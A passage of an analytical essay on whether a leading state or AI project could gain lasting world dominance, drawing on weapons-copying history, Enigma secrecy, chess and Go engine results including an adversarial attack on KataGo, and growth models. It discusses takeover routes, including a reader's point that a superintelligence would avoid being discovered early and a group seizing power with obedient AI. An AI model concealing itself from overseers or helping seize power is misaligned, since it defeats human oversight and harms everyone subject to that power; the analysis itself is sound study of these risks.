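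Every government that kept trying to build the bomb succeeded, except some that war or outside pressure interrupted. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. That delay may be enough for a leader who needs only a few years.

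### Thousands of parts that must work together

Imitation may have become harder since the 1940s. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Gilli and Gilli challenge the common assumption that a rising state can free-ride on the leader's research. They say that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier can easily acquire the necessary skills and facilities and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. They think these conditions held around 1900 but that neither holds for advanced weapons now.

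Their main reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 carried about 1,000 lines of software, against 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Any two components might interfere with each other, and *n* components form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an aircraft with 300 components has about 45,000 possible conflicts and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. These counts overstate the difficulty, because most parts never affect one another and engineers divide a system into modules so that they won't. But the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts, and a blueprint doesn't show how the original team found and removed the conflicts.

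Small errors can also matter a great deal. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating are meant to hide it from radar, but three screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch can make it visible. Someone copying the aircraft from stolen drawings would need to know which tolerances were critical and have workers who could meet them.

To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compared Germany's attempt to imitate HMS *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. *Dreadnought* was a British battleship of 1906 whose main guns were all of the same large calibre, and it made earlier battleships obsolete. They chose cases for which other explanations would predict the wrong outcome. Germany had a comparable battleship in service by 1909 despite serious obstacles. China had many advantages, including global trade and large-scale cyber espionage, but was still struggling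 to match the F-22 when the study ended in 2018.

Japan's history allows a similar comparison within one country. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-built warships, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was a world leader in high technology and had American help, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was derived from and cost at least twice as much.

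Two main cases are too few to establish a general law, and these two may not be comparable. Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs, objected that *Dreadnought* combined existing kinds of guns, armour and engines in a new arrangement, which a rival could understand by looking at the ship, whereas the F-22 depended on parts and materials that were themselves new. The Gillis called his points "very valid" in their reply, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). If Farley is right, the difference between the cases may be due to the type of invention as much as to the passage of a century.

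Farley's other criticism matters more for a would-be singleton. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he accepted that the Gillis had a strong case about the most advanced systems, but pointed out that many of the weapons governments worry about are much easier to master. Cruise and ballistic missiles are within reach of many industrial countries. Complexity might therefore stop rivals from copying a leader's best aircraft and still leave them able to do a great deal of damage.

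China's record since then offers evidence for both sides. The Gillis pointed to its trouble with jet engines in the second part of their reply, also in The Diplomat. An engine that fails one time in a thousand is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. But MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), an analysis by an American research organisation, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology, while agreeing that advanced systems are hard to copy. China now flies stealth fighters in large numbers, and in December 2024 onlookers photographed two new tailless combat aircraft over Chinese cities. Outsiders can't judge how well any of them would do against an F-22, but the fact that China had not caught up by 2018 doesn't show that it will still be behind in 2030.

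### The industry behind the machine

A rival may know what to make but lack the tools to make it. In the Cold War the US Navy developed propellers that made its submarines much harder to hear. The Soviet Union learned how from the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to cut the blades. The barrier therefore depended on every capable supplier refusing to sell it better ones. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought milling machines from a Japanese company and their controls from a Norwegian one, in breach of Western export rules.

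A rival that buys the equipment for a technology may still lack the tacit knowledge to use it. Iraq began its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s with plenty of money and many trained scientists. It bought vacuum furnaces for casting uranium, presses for explosives and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the effort in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that a shortage of skilled people held back both the production of uranium and the design of the weapon. Iraq had also lost its intended source of plutonium to an Israeli air raid in 1981.

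Gilli and Gilli use the term *absorptive capacity* for everything a country needs before it can benefit from someone else's technology: laboratories, test sites, factories, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. They think this capacity has become more specialised. Car manufacturers could switch to making aircraft in the First World War, whereas a modern shipyard worker needs six to eight years to reach 90 percent of full productivity in a single trade.

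The machines that print the most advanced computer chips are today's clearest example of a technology that is hard to copy. They use extreme-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. To make the light, a laser strikes about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and direct the beam with extremely smooth mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but chips made this way did not appear in commercial products until 2019.

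The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. If they are right, China will have reached this point about 11 years after ASML's customers did. ASML began shipping a more precise generation of machines in 2023.

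Eleven years would be a very long lag by the standards of Bostrom's table. The former employees probably did much to shorten it, because they brought experience that a stolen drawing doesn't contain.

A country that wants to dominate may itself lack the industrial depth that makes a technology hard to copy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that no country makes advanced chips alone. If the United States cut itself off from its trading partners, it too would have to rediscover ASML's know-how.

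### Copies that arrive too late

An accurate copy can still be out of date by the time it is ready, like the stolen designs in Kokotajlo's argument. Suppose a leader brings out a new generation of a weapon every 20 years and a rival needs 10 years to copy each one. The rival then has an up-to-date weapon half the time. If the leader shortens its cycle to 5 years, every copy is two generations old when it enters service, even though the rival copies just as fast as before.

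The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber from three aircraft that made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, after missions against Japanese targets. Stalin ordered an exact copy in 1945. Engineers took one aircraft apart, flew the second, and kept the third for reference. American aluminium sheet was made in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so they had to reconsider the thickness and weight of many parts. The engineers used Soviet engines and guns. The copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than five years after the B-29 did, and entered service in 1949.

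By then the United States had flown the B-47, a jet bomber. The Soviet Union had copied the older B-29, and in 1951 Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped sending them out by day.

But the Tu-4 still gave the Soviet Union an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, and one dropped a bomb in a test in October 1951. The obsolescence of a rival's weapons protects a leader best when those weapons must fight the leader's own directly, as fighters do. It helps much less when the rival only needs to get a bomb through, because an old bomb can still destroy a city. The Tu-4 also shows that a determined state could copy the most advanced technology of the 1940s, since the B-29 was about as complicated as any machine of its day. Gilli and Gilli would reply that the most advanced technology has since become much more complicated.

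### Why it helps to know that a thing can be done

A leader that uses a new technology in public shows its rivals that the technology works, even if it keeps the designs secret. Before the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, it was far from obvious that they would work. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who later led the work on explosives at Los Alamos, had argued that an atomic bomb would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale.

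Doubt about whether a technology is possible can stop a programme from starting. Suppose a weapon would be worth ten times what it costs to develop, and a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it can be made to work. The expected return is only half the cost, so the government does nothing. Once a rival has exploded one, the chance that it can be done is 100 percent. The government may still doubt that it can build one itself, but many projects that looked foolish will now look worthwhile.

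This is roughly what happened after Hiroshima. In 1945 the Soviet Union suddenly went from a modest research effort to an all-out one, which MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute partly to the proof that a bomb could be built and partly to the threat the country now faced. Britain's test in 1952 had a similar effect in France, where people had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb. The French government committed itself to developing nuclear weapons two years later. China's test in 1964 then showed poorer countries that they might not need to be highly industrialised to build one.

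Rivals save more time if they also learn *how* the technology was built, even in outline. If there are five plausible ways to build a device, only one of which works, and each takes two years to test, a laboratory that tries them one at a time in random order will need six years on average. Knowing that one of the five works would keep the laboratory from giving up after three failures, but wouldn't shorten that average. Knowing which one works would cut the time to two years.

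In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project, which revealed that the Americans had produced both plutonium and uranium-235. Together, the report and Fuchs's material gave the Soviet team the confidence to concentrate on plutonium first, without an equally urgent effort to enrich uranium. Forethought suggests that in 2024 OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it, with a graph showing that its answers improved as it spent more computing power on them.

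A leader could avoid giving such hints by never using or revealing its technology. But a secret weapon cannot deter rivals, and as soon as it wins a battle, they know that such a weapon is possible. Secrecy therefore suits a technology that its owner needs to use only once, or one whose effects others would attribute to something else.

### What advanced AI might change

Nobody has yet seen a serious contest in which highly capable AI systems worked both to maintain these barriers and to overcome them, so claims about their effect are untested arguments. Several of these arguments favour the leader. If AI systems did most of the design work, they could presumably handle devices with far more parts than human teams can, which by the Gillis' reasoning would make the devices harder to imitate. They could also develop new generations faster, so more copies would be obsolete by the time rivals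 finished them.

Secrecy might become easier as well. Los Alamos needed thousands of people, and one physicist, Klaus Fuchs, was enough to give away the bomb's design. If a project employed only a few dozen people and a very large number of AI systems, rivals would have fewer people to recruit, bribe or hire away, and the project would be unlikely to have ASML's trouble with former engineers.

But a thief could steal more if an AI had learned to do the work. The stolen atomic documents were incomplete because much of the skill was in people's hands and heads, which nobody could copy. A trained AI model's skill is stored in a computer file. A spy who stole that file would have both the design and something like the experienced designer, provided his government had the computers to run the model. Automation may therefore weaken tacit knowledge as a barrier just as it strengthens secrecy, and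 a single theft would harm the leader far more than Fuchs's spying harmed the United States.

Followers could also use their own AI. Iraq's programme was short of skilled people, and an AI that could advise on metallurgy, explosives and electronics would have supplied some of the missing expertise. AI systems could also examine captured software line by line, work out what each part of a captured machine does, and suggest which experiments to run next. If the leader sold its products, followers would have plenty to study, since Forethought thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining chips, phones or robots and taking them apart.

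Forethought asks whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help anyone copy their technology. That might hold back a follower who depended on the leader's AI, as Wei Dai imagined for AI research, but not one whose own AI was nearly as good. The effect would therefore depend heavily on how quickly rivals can copy the AI models themselves.

Neither side could speed up everything. Suppose a rival needs two years to design a copy and three years to build the factories. If AI makes the design ten times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the total falls from 5 years to 3.2, almost all of it construction. The leader would have to build factories too, and those are hard to hide. AI that could run robots to build the factories would also shorten construction, for whichever side had the robots.

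The location of factories may then matter as much as who has the best designs. Forethought expects that even if the United States had a big lead in AI, most manufacturing would happen abroad, because most of the world's workers and machines are there. Workers in a German factory might build a better robot with instructions from an American AI, but the finished robots and the people who had learned to make them would be in Germany. The US government could forbid such arrangements, but American AI companies would lose a great deal of income and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

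## Could rivals fail to see or anticipate what the leader can do?

Rivals will not try to steal or copy a technology they have never heard of, and they can prepare for it only by luck. A leader might therefore stay ahead by having capabilities nobody else notices, or by using familiar ones in ways nobody expects.

A leader can surprise its rivals in three ways, and the Second World War provides an example of each. A rival may not know that a capability exists, as German commanders did not know that the Allies could read messages enciphered on Enigma machines. Or a rival may know about a capability but not foresee how an enemy will use it. American naval officers were familiar with torpedoes dropped from aircraft, but in 1941 many of them thought that Pearl Harbor was too shallow for such an attack. The Japanese navy solved the problem by adding wooden fins to its torpedoes. Finally, a rival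 may understand both the capability and its likely use and still be unable to counter it. British intelligence knew a good deal about the German V-2 rocket before the first one hit London in September 1944, but Britain could not shoot one down in flight.

A would-be singleton ultimately needs technologies that its rivals cannot counter. Keeping rivals ignorant of those technologies helps mainly by delaying their search for a counter. Even such a technology may not be enough. Britain had no counter to the V-2, which killed more than 2,500 people there without changing the course of the war.

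### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky, who debated sudden jumps in AI with Hanson, uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for cases where an observer is more confident about the outcome of a more intelligent opponent's actions than about the actions themselves. He named it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected Vinge's attempt at a story about a superhumanly intelligent person, saying nobody could write such a story.

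*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. But they knew it would look for moves that led to a win, and they could reasonably expect it to beat almost anyone.

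An observer can know more about the result of a chess game than about the moves that produce it. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that Deep Blue will play move A, 30% for B and 10% for C. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery with those odds. The observer's predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but he should expect Deep Blue to win far more often. If Deep Blue plays C, the move is probably better than he thought, whereas C from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move. He can't work out this difference from the probabilities alone because he lacks the computing power to follow every line of play to its end.

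The rivals of a much more capable actor might similarly have good reason to expect defeat and yet be unable to name the attack they should prepare for. However, chess players don't need to predict a move to answer it, because they see it before they reply. Vingean uncertainty is most dangerous when the opponent's first move leaves no time to respond.

### Using facts that the other side does not know

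Deep Blue's opponents knew all the rules and could see every piece, but a more serious kind of surprise comes from options the weaker side has never considered. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an opponent as *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it can't reach out and knock over the pieces.

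In the strong version of the idea, the opponent also knows relevant facts that the observer doesn't. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone in the 10th century how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. He could suggest diverting a stream through the living room. But he would not think of an air conditioner, and even if he saw a blueprint, he would have no reason to expect it to work, because he wouldn't know how a gas's pressure affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

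Ten years of progress can put a technology beyond rivals' understanding if it includes a discovery in basic science. A physicist in 1930 who saw a drawing of the atomic bomb could not have understood it, because nobody discovered the neutron until 1932 or nuclear fission until 1938. By 1940, physicists in several countries could have judged the same drawing. A head start of a year or two would have the same effect only if research went much faster than in the past and the leader kept the underlying science secret.

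How often this could happen again depends on how much remains to be discovered. The LessWrong entry describes human psychology as complicated, poorly understood and full of past surprises, so a far more intelligent actor might well find ways to influence people that nobody has thought of. Chemistry is much better understood, and no amount of intelligence should make it possible to turn lead into gold by chemical reactions. The entry also uses the apparent absence of alien visitors as weak evidence against a discovery such as faster-than-light travel. Science was incomplete in every earlier century, though, so important discoveries probably remain.

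### What unequal games show

In chess, the value of skill can be measured in material, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes an amateur's games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. On equal terms, his rating gave him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, about half when it started without two bishops, and won or drew nearly all when it started without a rook. He concluded that there is always some disadvantage too large for intelligence to overcome.

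This level depends on the program. Stockfish looks for the best moves against a perfect opponent, which is not much use when a perfect opponent would win anyway. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, another program, have made versions for handicap games that aim for positions where strong human players are likely to go wrong. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in such games the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that giving away another pawn or two can help. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games when Leela plays without its queen.

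The table gives other recent results. The first two come from Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and the last from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A draw counts as half a point.

| What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Opponent | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | A few minutes | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players | 14–2 |
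| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong players in Jerusalem, mostly below master level | 22–9 |
| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, although masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97% on a measure of how closely their moves matched a computer's. The humans who lost knew that their opponent would set traps, but fell into them anyway.

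Extra time helps the weaker side a great deal. When Leela started without a rook, it performed about 600 rating points worse in slow games than in fast ones. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster, beat Leela in a slow match in which it started without a knight. If real conflicts are similar, superior intelligence would help a leader most if it could force its rivals to respond in minutes. Simplifying the position also helps the weaker side. Both titotal and the winners in Jerusalem exchanged pieces until the engine had few left to set traps with.

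The best evidence that a stronger player can have a hidden weakness comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games, even with KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans. It won by luring KataGo into letting a large ring of KataGo's stones be captured. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program, because it was not otherwise good at Go. Human experts then learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help, one of them even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

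Wang and colleagues could let their program practise against KataGo as often as it needed to, and training it took a little under 14% as much computing power as training KataGo had. A secretive leader's rivals wouldn't have a copy of its AI to practise on, but they might find a weakness by practising on a similar system, since the same trick also worked against other Go programs. KataGo also remained vulnerable after further training meant to protect it.

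### Where the real world differs from a board game

Unlike chess and Go, a struggle for world power has no fixed rules, and rivals can't see each other's whole position. Alignment Forum's *rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many possible strategies for humans to search and they don't know enough about how it works to rule out many outcomes. Even a real game of chess takes place in a rich domain. Another Alignment Forum entry points out that a player might bribe his opponent, distract him, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent had cheated.

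Moves off the board probably favour the more intelligent side on the whole, because it would be better at finding them. titotal accepts that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all help it. But the less intelligent side can also form an alliance, cut off the leader's electricity or bomb its computers, and it may start with an advantage far larger than an extra queen. An AI project that its opponents discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while it still relied on people to keep its computers running. One of titotal's readers objected that a superintelligence would take care not to be discovered so early.

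A would-be singleton has to win, but a rival that only wants to stay independent can settle for a draw. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get because Leela would generally accept one when it was far behind. A leader with the means to continue the contest might be less willing to accept a draw.

Chess players can also learn from a defeat and play again. titotal lost about 20 games with an extra rook before he drew one, and he took about 30 more to win one. A state that has lost a war for world domination might not get a second attempt.

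### How the Allies hid that they could read Enigma

Germany used Enigma machines to encipher its military messages. Polish mathematicians first broke the military version in December 1932, and in July 1939 they gave their methods to Britain and France. Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park later read a large part of Germany's radio traffic. They and their American allies called the most valuable intelligence from this traffic *Ultra*. German experts knew that someone could in theory break Enigma, but thought it would take an impractical amount of work. They never seriously accepted that the Allies were doing it.

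To keep this secret, the Allies had to give the enemy another explanation for everything they did with the intelligence. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a declassified study by an American intelligence board, lists the main methods. Before attacking a target they had found through a decoded message, the Allies sent an aircraft that could plausibly have spotted it. They attributed information to a less important code, or to prisoners, deserters or secret agents, some of them invented. They worked conclusions into ordinary intelligence summaries without giving the source, and they left the exact time and place of enemy operations out of written orders, in case the enemy captured the orders.

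The deception worked. When German submarines kept being sunk in the Atlantic, their commanders concluded that the Allies had much better long-range detection equipment. The head of German naval intelligence had investigated Enigma's security in 1941 and blamed British radio direction-finding for the suspicious losses. This explanation was easier to believe because the Allies did have good direction-finding equipment.

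This secrecy made the intelligence less useful. Early in the war, Britain passed off its best decoded messages as reports from secret agents, and USCIB records that some recipients threw them away as the work of untrustworthy scoundrels. According to a US Army report released by the NSA, special officers showed Ultra messages to a few authorised people in a guarded room or tent, then destroyed the messages or sent them back for destruction. When two headquarters had to share a unit that received the messages, they might get only one delivery a day. The rules required armies in the field to use an enciphering method so slow that its operators handled at most a third as many messages as those who used machines. A congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor found that officials had guarded the secret of the decoded Japanese messages so closely that many people who needed the information never received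 it.

Ultra therefore shows that a state can hide a major capability throughout a war, but may have to limit its use to keep it secret. If, for example, each use has a 2% chance of revealing the capability, the chance that it is still secret is about half after 35 uses and 13% after 100. A leader can reduce the risk by using cover stories or by saving the capability for the few occasions that matter most.

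Ultra was also fragile. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the Allies could hardly read the submarines' messages for the next ten months. Germany was tightening its security and had not discovered that the Allies were reading Enigma messages. Historians disagree about how much the intelligence mattered. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and wrote the official history of British intelligence, believed that the Allies would have won without it but thought that it shortened the war by two to four years. Others have suggested as little as three months.

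### How soon victims of surprise have adapted

New weapons have often surprised opponents, but usually not for long. On 22 April 1915, German troops released chlorine gas near Ypres and opened a gap of about four miles in the Allied line. The German command had treated the attack largely as a trial and had few reserves ready to advance through the gap. Allied soldiers were improvising masks within days, and Britain used gas itself five months later.

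In the autumn of 1939, Germany began laying magnetic mines, which exploded when a ship's steel hull disturbed the magnetic field around them. Britain recovered one intact from a mudflat in November, and within months it was fitting ships with electric cables to reduce their magnetism. Navy experts understood the mine quickly because Britain had made its own magnetic mines in 1918.

British bombers first dropped *Window*, strips of foil that confused German radar, over Hamburg in July 1943. They lost only 12 of 791 aircraft that night. Britain had held Window back for more than a year for fear that Germany would copy it. Germany had already developed the same thing and held it back for the same reason. The German air force soon sent up fighters that relied less on radar, and then introduced a radar that Window didn't affect. In March 1944, Britain lost 95 of 795 bombers in a single raid on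 Nuremberg.

The atomic bomb comes closest to a decisive surprise. Japan announced its surrender nine days after the attack on Hiroshima, although historians still argue about how much the bomb contributed and how much the Soviet Union's declaration of war did. The United States was already close to defeating Japan, and the bomb did not let it dominate the Soviet Union.

These cases can't establish how often surprise is decisive, because they are famous, and writers pay less attention to secret weapons that achieved nothing. They do suggest why it often isn't. The attacker may have too few of the new weapons or be unready to exploit the first success, and the victim survives long enough to learn. A leader with advanced AI might avoid both mistakes by planning the first use more carefully and striking everywhere at once. Takahashi similarly allows that an actor with a temporary, nearly decisive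 advantage might make it permanent before the others have time to restore the balance.

### What a secret project gives away

A project large enough to change the balance of power may be hard to hide, because it needs buildings, electricity, unusual materials and many people. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this probably meant a secret weapons programme. After the first American test in 1945, the photographic company Kodak found radioactive dust in its packaging, and one of its scientists worked out that the dust must have come from an atomic explosion.

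AI projects also leave traces. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) estimates that the computers running the Go program AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts in a 2016 match, while its human opponent's brain used about 20 watts. The largest AI data centres now use thousands of times more power than AlphaGo did, and satellites can photograph them.

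But the rivals who most need to know about a large project don't always find out about it. Germany and Japan never learned how far the Manhattan Project had got. Bletchley Park and its outstations employed nearly 10,000 people by the end of the war, and Germany did not find out what they were doing. The traces a project leaves also show its size better than what it has achieved. A photograph of a data centre can't show whether the AI inside has made an important discovery, and a better algorithm may need no new buildings.

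Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a project they know about. On 3 September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, which had taken place five days earlier. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Once a leader uses a capability, rivals can see at least some of what it does. This partly answers the argument from air conditioning. A 10th-century visitor couldn't have judged the blueprint, but he would have felt the cold air as soon as someone switched the machine on. He would then have had a reason to find out how it worked, even if that took a very long time.

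Rivals may also find it easier to understand a new idea than to come up with it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers searched AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play chess far better than any human, for concepts that did not appear in human games. They showed examples to four of the world's top grandmasters, who all did better on test positions afterwards. Go players also improved after the arrival of superhuman programs, according to *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). Even their moves that differed from the computer's choices got better, so they were not just memorising. But these players could study the programs freely, which a secretive leader would not allow, and they remain much weaker than the programs.

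A counter may require even less understanding. Wu points out that rivals can avoid domination if they have something that works against a breakthrough, even if they can't match it. Wu thinks finding a counter usually takes less time than achieving domination, partly because turning a discovery into a usable weapon takes so long. Scientists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, but nobody tested a bomb until July 1945. The argument is weaker if rivals don't learn of the discovery until the weapon is ready, and some weapons have no good counter even then. The main answer to nuclear weapons has been the threat to use them in return.

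### What the leader cannot foresee

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who predicted a discovery in full would already have made it, much as anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue.

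Popper's argument supports the idea that rivals may fail to foresee what a leader will invent, but it also applies to the leader. Popper held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. A leader therefore can't be certain that its next ten years of research will keep it safe, or that no rival will discover something it has missed.

The argument doesn't make the two sides equal, however. A leader further along the same path can predict many of its rivals' discoveries because it has already made them. An engineer today knows what a 10th-century inventor would have to learn before he could build an air conditioner. The leader is more exposed to rivals who take a different path. Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital notes that an agent can be unpredictable without being more intelligent if it searches among options that the observer handles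 badly. The program that beat KataGo was one such agent.

The leader may also fail to notice a rival. Wu suggests that some competitors could develop their AI in secret, so the leader would not know whom to stop. Takahashi adds that a would-be singleton has to predict accidents and changes in the environment as well as its rivals' behaviour, since any of these could upset its plans.

Britain had this problem despite Ultra. While the Allies were reading Enigma messages, German codebreakers were reading much of the traffic in the cipher that the British, American and Canadian navies used to direct Atlantic convoys. Decoded German messages eventually helped the Allies discover the leak, but they did not replace the cipher until June 1943.

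## Do economic models predict that leads grow or shrink?

A leader that cannot foresee every rival discovery would be safer if its lead kept growing, because a rival that made a lucky breakthrough would then be starting from further behind. Economists can study whether a lead is likely to grow by modeling what makes an economy grow, giving one country a small advantage, and calculating whether that advantage grows or fades. The results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, but they show which assumptions matter.

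### How a larger economy could pull away

In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson points out that growth in recent history has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, one that produces eight times as much as the other will still do so a century later.

Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A rich country today can build more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. If it could, extra output would pay for extra labour, which would produce still more output, and the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

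He illustrates the idea with *hyperbolic* growth, in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start, *Y*(*t*) is its output *t* years later, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. If *k* is 0.04, a country that starts with an output of 1 initially grows at 4% a year, and one that starts with 0.5 initially grows at 2%.

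| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 24 | 25 | 0.96 | 26 |

The smaller country would reach an output of 1 in year 25, so it stays 25 years behind while the gap in output widens, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars.

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 25, so it must fail before then, but Davidson's argument depends only on a period of very fast growth. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same path and growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country.

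### Trade, supplies and imitation

The discussion so far has ignored trade. When countries trade, Davidson says, the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with it, and both sides followed Davidson's equation, the American share would fall from 25% to about 5% in 30 years (with world output starting at 1 and *k* at 0.04). In this scenario, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

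Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take one country past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have over 70% of the total, and the same rise would give China two-thirds. The comparison is generous because Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with less than a tenth of world output. An alliance may reach the threshold more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half.

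A country that cut itself off would also lose suppliers it can't quickly replace, such as the chip-machine maker ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut everyone's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was about to start doubling every year, it would soon recover. It might not have to stop trading, because a credible threat to do so could win it terms that preserved its lead.

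This reply depends on every country losing about the same proportion of its output. If the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the other countries lose half of theirs, both sides end up with 20% of the old world total and the leader no longer has a majority. A country that specialises in AI and imports most of its hardware could well lose more than its trading partners.

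Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. After the Second World War, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States, partly by adopting technology that already existed. To prevent this, a leading country would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad. Each company would want to sell because it would keep the profit, while the country would lose part of its lead. Only a government could hold all the companies back, and it would have to make its citizens poorer for a time to gain a larger share of future output. Davidson expects that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies for this purpose.

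His last objection is that a bloc that leaves others behind sets a precedent for its own members to split. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a country, whose government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away, or an alliance with a strong shared ideology. One of his readers was less sure about governments, because extremely fast growth might concentrate wealth in a small elite that no longer needed the rest of the population.

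Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also do it, using obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Growth might give a country its advantage without any hostile act, but to make the advantage last, the country would still have to deny others its technology and perhaps also claim most of the resources in space.

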